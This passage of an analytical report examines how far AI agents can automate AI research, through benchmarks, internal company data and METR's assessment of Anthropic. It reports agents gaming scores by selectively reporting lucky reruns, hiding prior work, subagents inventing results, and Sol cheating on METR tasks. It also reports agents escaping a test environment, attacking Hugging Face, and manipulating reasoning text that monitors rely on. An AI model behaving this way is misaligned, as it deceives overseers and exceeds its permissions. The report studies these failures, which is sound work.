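Both agents had rerun nearly identical training runs, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a high score. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the scores of a single method vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, in the usual bell-shaped way. One run then has a 93.3% chance of landing less than 1.5 points above the method's true average. The chance that ten runs all do so is

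0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

On average, then, the best of ten runs is about 1.5 points too high, and half the time it is too high by at least that much. The best of 100 runs is about 2.5 points too high. An agent that reports only its best run can therefore make a useless method look like an improvement, and it can make the apparent improvement larger by using more computing time for extra runs.

The reruns would have been good practice if the agents had averaged the results, because the average of ten runs is typically off by only 0.3 points.

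Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both models had recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's left them out. The agents in Chen's alignment experiment had also resubmitted methods in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and agents on PostTrainBench had broken explicit rules. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of Fable 5 and Sol's behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The transcripts make pure confusion hard to believe, but a model can write that a step is misleading and still treat it as part of the task.

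The write-ups also made the methods look newer and more useful than they were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely mentioned earlier work, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had started from that work. Few of the individual statements were false, so a reader could check every sentence and still believe that the method was new and that it worked. Someone has to read the code and logs to catch the problem, which takes up part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

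### When the models already knew the answer

Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. This spoiled the test of invention, but it allowed Epoch to test whether an agent could carry out an idea it already knew.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. Astra didn't mention SDPO or any other earlier work in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the method, but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

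Even agents that had the paper didn't match its result, so part of the shortfall comes from carrying out the idea. Fable 5.1 gave up in much the same way as the weaker models in Prime Intellect's speedruns. It isn't clear how much of the shortfall is specific to agents, because people often struggle to reproduce published results too. A human team with the same paper, code and 3,000 GPU-hours would provide a useful comparison.

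SDPO is also a demanding standard. Epoch picked it because it had succeeded, and most attempts by human researchers to improve post-training presumably don't produce anything as good. An agent could fail to match SDPO and still be as inventive as an ordinary researcher. Because SDPO was the only target, the results may depend on how hard that idea is to find.

Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's best models could do. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, early testers found that the model refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. But the limits can't have blocked all such work, since Fable 5 won Prime Intellect's August speedrun by a wide margin. The limits also don't apply to Sol.

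Fable has shown some inventiveness where attempts take little time. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Fable added innovations to the leading recipe. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't do this, so they started from an older recipe. Most of their gains came from cutting its training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Each solution's score is an average over 200 runs, so lucky reruns can't explain the difference.

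### Two unpublished papers

InnovationEval still ended in a score that an agent could try to raise. In many research projects, part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public. That paper's authors then grade the agent's own paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

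The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, and whether several such changes can be combined. The other was about designing an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differs from the old in a way that makes the predictions less accurate, but not when the difference is harmless, and it has to work without access to the right answers.

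The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional credit for renting chips, and full internet access. The papers' authors helped set these budgets.

The graders rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, called its choice of experiments "bizarre". The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example". The agent also built an alarm that ignores the model's internals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

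The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. People stepped in to repair a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable final draft. Kirgis and colleagues had polled their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about errors expected some that the agents couldn't resolve.

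Both graders also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, and similar to their own early approaches. The trouble came afterwards.

### How the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their experiments, didn't back out of dead ends, managed their resources badly, and lost track of instructions.

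The misjudgment began with small tests, in which the agents tried out their hypotheses on artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them if the results were disappointing. Small tests often miss real effects. If a new method raises accuracy from 50% to 55% and an agent tries it on 50 examples, chance moves the measured accuracy by about seven points in either direction. Roughly a quarter of the time, the test will show no gain. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

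The personality agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three approaches. It tried one, got some encouraging results, and stopped exploring after five hours. Much later, it ran a fair comparison with a rival method, which overturned its main claim. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline.

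The agents could send drafts to automatic reviewers, including a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but listed them as minor, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They rarely used the option of starting over with a new subagent with no information about the failed approach. One of the outside reviewing tools was more lenient, and both agents gave its praise too much weight.

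Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could help train better researchers, because it seems to be better at judging research than the agents are at doing it. This would be an example of the generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues measured on mathematics. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. A simple check would be to have the actual reviewer assess the human authors' papers too.

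The agents could see how much money and time they had left and had instructions to use it, but the personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, soon after another rejection from its own reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues think that models learn how long work takes from human writing, and fail to account for being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The agents also ignored rules they had acknowledged at the start, such as the conference's nine-page limit. Both papers exceeded it, which would have disqualified them before any reviewer read them.

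Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents did not exaggerate. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with bold claims but withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case. The difference may be that agents in InnovationEval could raise their score through reruns, while these agents had no similarly easy way to improve a weak paper. The models also differed, so this is only a guess.

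### How much weight the two rejections can bear

Two papers are a small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, they would still fail on both about half the time. The rejections therefore rule out an agent that usually succeeds, but not one that occasionally does. Occasional success might be enough for a company that could afford to run a hundred projects, if it could pick out the good papers.

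The graders are coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had answered the same questions in their own way. Two members of the core team, Kapoor and Narayanan, also argue in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that faster progress on narrow, checkable tasks won't lead to broad self-improvement. The team discloses these possible biases and has released the reviews. Bias could easily turn a borderline acceptance into a rejection, but the faults in these papers were not subtle, and the automatic reviewers had independently found many of them.

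The agents also had only six days for work that took the human authors months. Nobody asked a human expert to answer either question under the same limit, so the study can't show how a person would have done. More time might not have helped these agents, though, since they left much of their budgets unspent.

The choice of scaffold is a more serious concern. A reader commented under Kapoor and Narayanan's essay that keeping to a budget, deciding when to stop exploring and calling in reviewers may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. A fault in OpenClaw also wiped the agent's working context 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the other, although the two papers were about equally poor.

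To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol had the opposite problem with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It began testing its best candidate at scale only when most of the money was gone. It found real data that had changed over time, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

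The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to study the logs of two trial runs and improve the OpenClaw scaffold. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single observations, and none seemed to address the main problems. Unlike the agent that rewrote AIDE²'s scaffold, Fable 5 had no hidden score to guide it, and it made some of the same mistakes as the agents it was trying to fix.

### Is research judgment improving?

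Other tests isolate smaller parts of research judgment, and newer models do better on them. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026 in which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

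Anthropic warns that the comparison with people is unfair because it picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement. If the 129 moments came from 1,000 decisions, Mythos Preview would improve on about 83 of the 1,000. But if it also made a worse choice in one in five of the other 871, it would make 174 worse, and the researcher would do better to ignore it. The test did not measure how it would do on those other decisions. The judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own, as Ansari and colleagues found with medical answers.

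The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the moments and the kind of judge stayed the same. It amounts to about 17 more wins, probably too many to be luck. Anthropic suggests research taste may be like explaining jokes, a skill that models lacked for a while and then acquired.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) offers stronger evidence. The model under test designs experiments for a fixed research problem and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Every model works with the same coding agent, so that coding skill isn't mistaken for judgment. Each of the eight problems has a limit of 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The models are compared with the best human attempt on each problem, from a group of 24 experts with at least two per problem.

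The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead over people is likely but its size is uncertain. Since December 2025, this ratio has doubled about every three months for leading models.

The final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of recent acceleration. Both trends can hold because research on a fixed problem usually brings large gains early and small ones later. If an expert's score rises slowly over the last 20 hours, a slightly better model can pass the expert's final score many hours sooner and with much less computing time. The three-month doubling is the relevant figure for how quickly an agent can reach a known standard, and the slower trend for how far it can go beyond it.

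Opus 5.5 did much better on *TasteVal* than the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested did in the shadow evaluations, but it is newer and its problems came with a score. Either difference could explain the gap, so the results don't contradict each other. A shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5 would help separate the two explanations. Newer models still fall short on some professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

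Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes choosing an interesting problem, which *TasteVal* leaves out. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested did as well without human starting ideas as with them, but people had already chosen their problems and benchmarks. The closest test of choosing questions comes from political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' questions and study designs with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

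## What happens inside the AI companies

Unlike most outside researchers, the leading AI companies can retrain the strongest models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described how agents help build their own products, and Anthropic let an outside evaluator look at some of its internal records.

### Sol post-trains Luna

In July 2026 OpenAI released three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the cheapest. At the launch it said that Sol had done Luna's post-training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, OpenAI's agent scaffold, telling it to find the right training configurations, pick suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers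 might previously have done this work.

Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later described the job more modestly. OpenAI already had most of the configuration from post-training Sol, and Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers about two extra weeks, and he still called the time saved "a huge deal".

Four weeks of skilled labour is a useful saving, but Sol mostly did an engineer's part of the work, adapting a post-training recipe that someone else had worked out and that had already produced a good model. Adapting a recipe still takes care, since the best settings change with model size and a wrong one can ruin an expensive run. The agents in PostTrainBench had no recipe to adapt and wrote their own code, but they only had to raise one score at a time, whereas Luna is a product that has to do many things well.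 Without a second Luna, post-trained by people, it is hard to tell whether Sol did the job as well as they would have.

Sol was also training Luna, a weaker model than itself. If Luna had then taken over as the researcher, the next round would have gone worse, at least by OpenAI's measure of research ability.

### The self-improvement index

That measure is an index of progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the company introduced in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its announcement of the three models. The index combines internal tests based on real AI research tasks. OpenAI lists four of them:

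| Test (scores in %) | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| KernelGen 1P | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| NanoGPT | 9.69 | 14.5 | 1.66 | 2.65 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 | 38.8 |
| Index | 57.9 | 56.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

Kernels are the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips, and NanoGPT is presumably related to the speedrun. OpenAI doesn't explain what the NanoGPT score of 9.69% is a percentage of, or how PostTrainBench Lite differs from the public benchmark. GPT-5.5 scores 38.8% on one version of PostTrainBench and 27.2% on the other, so the two aren't interchangeable.

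The company doesn't explain how it calculates the index either. A plain average of the four tests would give Sol 47% and GPT-5.5 30%, far below the published figures. Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the tests and less than a point better on debugging, but its index is slightly higher. No fixed set of weights turns these scores into all four index values, so OpenAI must be including tests it doesn't list or rescaling the scores before combining them.

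Sol beat GPT-5.5 on every listed test, so it is very probably the better research assistant. It is unclear how much better, because the 16.2-point gap is on an index that outsiders cannot calculate. The largest gain was in writing kernels, where a program can check the result. On NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite, the two tests closest to improving a model, the cheaper Terra scored higher than Sol.

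According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three models reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety policy. R&D World reports that METR also tested Sol and concluded that it does not enable fully automated AI research. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated on some tasks, so its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable.

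### OpenAI's research intern

In September OpenAI published a longer account, *Research acceleration* (2026). A year earlier it had set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it now announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) describes the researcher as a system that could choose its own research questions.

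The definition of an intern leaves out the parts of research that agents did badly in the shadow evaluations, and OpenAI's data are consistent with those weaknesses. The company classified the text its agents produce by research phase. Agents produced more text for every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the last six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI uses an AI classifier for this count and includes only tasks whose outcome it could determine.

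Agents seem to be good at fixing broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agents running for each eight-hour human day. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

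### What OpenAI cannot yet do safely

In the same document, OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement by systems that reliably behave as intended. It adds that safety research may not keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used and brought it back with heavy restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In August, further restrictions on its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, cut the computing for experiments on that class of model by 59% in a week. Work on other models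 took up about 85% of the freed computing, so the controls mostly shifted training to other models instead of reducing it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote at the same time that reading an agent's written reasoning, one of the main ways to check on it, is becoming less reliable. Kahn reports that Astra can manipulate that text and that models can now finish some complicated tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and he hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. He also argues that the need for defensive systems is the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, and it's not obvious how a company should follow both pieces of advice.

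### Why heavy use need not mean fast progress

Kahn's article describes the 3.1 agent-workdays as "more than three days of research output", but the figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to it as one that spends them finding a serious bug. Counting the text that agents produce has the same problem. OpenAI found that researchers' daily output from GPT-5.6 during internal testing was more than twice the highest level for GPT-5.5, and that internal use of agents had grown about 22-fold in six months. Researchers may have got more done, or they may have delegated tasks they would previously have skipped. OpenAI acknowledges that these figures do not measure research progress on their own.

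Counting experiments is a slightly better measure. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But it also had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

Amdahl's law applies to people's work as well as to programs. Suppose a project takes ten days, four of them spent writing code and six spent waiting for training runs, interpreting results and deciding what to do. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, the four days shrink to half a day and the project takes six and a half days, so it gets done about one and a half times as fast. Further improvements in coding could save at most another half a day.

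### How much Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2026 account gives a real figure much like the one in this example. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

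Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. No company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so it would be wrong to count all four years as time saved.

To estimate productivity more directly, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. But Anthropic cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and believes the true figure for March was somewhat below four.

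In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research offers a much lower guess, about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Redwood calls this a low-confidence estimate. It also estimates that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, since research needs more than people. If both guesses are right, AI was adding fairly little to Anthropic's pace that spring.

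Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff give it reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judges success. One of these tasks was to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

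Anthropic says people still contribute mostly judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Its next-step test supports this more strongly than the headline result suggests, because that result covers only moments where the researcher had taken a detour. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the comparisons.

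Anthropic argues that progress would still speed up if Claude never learned this kind of judgment, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Each person could then direct far more work. That is a fair point about ordinary progress, but the company has already hit a limit, because people have to review the code and Claude writes it faster than they can review it. So Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change first. A retrospective test found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

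### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure from inside Anthropic how fast the company's models were improving. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They also saw scores for unreleased models, which matters because a company can use a model in its research long before the public hears of it.

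METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's main analysis found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

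That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions. Scores on the newest models suggest a lasting change rather than a single jump, but 1.9 is best read as the middle of a wide range.

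### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had simply increased its training compute faster than before. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them 1.2 times as fast without AI.

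The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 is another reason to distrust them as a guide to the pace of research. Brinsa notes that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

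Most of this help goes to people doing research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". At Anthropic, each new Claude helps people build the next one, and this loop appears to be speeding up. But people still do much of the work that the model would do in a closed loop.

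### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

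The details Anthropic removed matter more for some conclusions than for others. Readers can see how METR's estimate from the benchmarks varied with the method, but they can check much less of the argument that AI caused the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights the finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers it one of the central conclusions. The finding would matter a great deal if true, but it depends on the kind of detail that Anthropic removed.

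Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Trade secrecy is a plausible reason for the redactions, since a list of what made Claude better would be worth a lot to a competitor. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

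METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

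### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects improvement in its models at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason, rather than growth in computing or other resources.

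In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, but no measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

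Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. Her conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because METR and the policy use different baselines. Suppose the score rose by an average of 10 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, but by 12 a year during an earlier, faster period. A current rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times METR's baseline but only about 1.6 times the policy's.

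Anthropic's own statement was more cautious. Cotra notes that in early November, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, it said in a filing to US regulators that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Under the policy, expecting a doubling is enough, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before observing one.

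## Compute, the cost of checking, and whether gains compound

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving now. Whether agents can keep raising that speed depends partly on how many experiments the available chips allow and whether each improvement helps produce the next.

### More agents, the same chips

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for experiments, and testing one change to a large model occupies 1,000 of them for a week, so the company can run ten tests a week. If it adds agents that propose a hundred times as many changes, it has more proposals to choose from but can still test only ten a week.

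Experiments already take up most of the research computing at leading companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into training that did not directly affect a released model. Agents also need chips to run on. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not say how large the share had become.

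Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. A standard formula for research output, when the two inputs matter equally, is

output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *L* is labour and *C* is compute. Suppose that both start at 1, and agents then multiply the labour by 100 while compute stays the same:

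| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how many agents the company adds. At σ = 0.5, for example, output can at most double.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. In the baseline version of its model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. In a version that allowed for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the leading models, σ was near 0, meaning that labour and compute could barely substitute for each other.

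The same history can support both answers. Suppose a company's compute grows tenfold while its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train. The company has ten times as many chip-hours but can run no more full-sized experiments than before, so its researchers benefit from the extra compute only if small experiments are good enough.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that better software alone could not cause an explosion of progress if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the existing estimates of σ inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers,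 twice the compute, or both. Some theoretical work, such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models how AI takes over research tasks from people but not how a shortage of experimental compute could slow it down.

The main reply is that agents can get more out of each experiment. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert while using less compute for experiments, and LM2LM replaced most of its training runs with predictions. Such savings have the same effect as adding chips. If agents halve the compute needed for each useful result, a company can get twice as many results, even when σ is close to 0.

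Halving the compute each experiment needs lets agents run twice as many experiments on the same chips, but they would have to keep finding such savings for research to keep speeding up. Small experiments can also mislead, since some changes that help small models do not help large ones. Gundlach and colleagues, cited in Cunningham's paper, estimate that better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. An agent that experiments only on small models could therefore miss much of the available progress.

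The world's total AI computing capacity is also growing about 3.3-fold a year, and companies with better models can earn more to buy chips. Expanding compute this way is slower than improving software because it depends on factories, power and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

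### The RSI Tax

Checking can take a lot of compute even when the agent does no training. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied agents that learn from their work while their weights stay fixed. The "tax" is the number of tokens an agent uses trying to improve itself, including attempts it discards.

The agents worked in a fixed order through two sets of tasks, 105 programming tasks from seven software projects and 89 command-line tasks. Zhang and colleagues scored each task before the agent could learn from it, and ran everything with two underlying models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Three of the methods they compared propose changes and test them by rerunning recent tasks. Of these, Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the scaffold, and EvoSkill writes reusable instructions.

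The simple baseline only keeps notes. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from the ones it failed and rewrites a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which goes into later prompts. It never tests whether the new note helps.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Total tokens (millions) | Checking as a share of improvement tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5 | 932 | – |
| Simple notes | 59.2 | 951 | 0 |
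| Meta-Harness | 57.1 | 2,553 | 74.8 |
| EvoSkill | 55.4 | 3,036 | 78.1 |
| RRSI | 54.9 | 2,727 | 93.6 |

The widely quoted range of 75% to 94% is checking's share of the tokens spent on improvement. Checking took about half to three-fifths of all tokens, including those spent on the tasks themselves.

On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest sets of instructions it already had, compared with 182 million to do the tasks. Some of this retesting happened because Zhang and colleagues changed the set of test tasks as new tasks arrived and rescored the old instructions each time, whereas the original EvoSkill uses a fixed set.

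These checks were costly but weak, because each used only the last two or four tasks. If the old and new versions each have a 50% chance of solving any task, the new version will still beat the old one on four tasks about 36% of the time by luck. An agent that tests this way can therefore accept useless changes even after a lot of checking.

The evidence is much stronger for token savings than for higher accuracy. Across the four combinations of model and task set, the notes used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average than each of the three more elaborate methods, a difference far too large to be noise. But in single runs, agents solved 225 of 388 tasks with the notes and 217 with Meta-Harness, so the notes may not be any better than Meta-Harness at raising accuracy.

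The methods that used the most tokens on improvement also had few tasks on which to recover them. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used 14% fewer tokens on the tasks themselves than the notes did, but it had used 578 million tokens on improvement. At that rate, it would need about 1,700 tasks to break even, and it had 89. An agent that serves thousands of customers a day could pass that point quickly. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because about 98% of the improvement tokens in Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were text that the model read, which usually costs less than text it writes.

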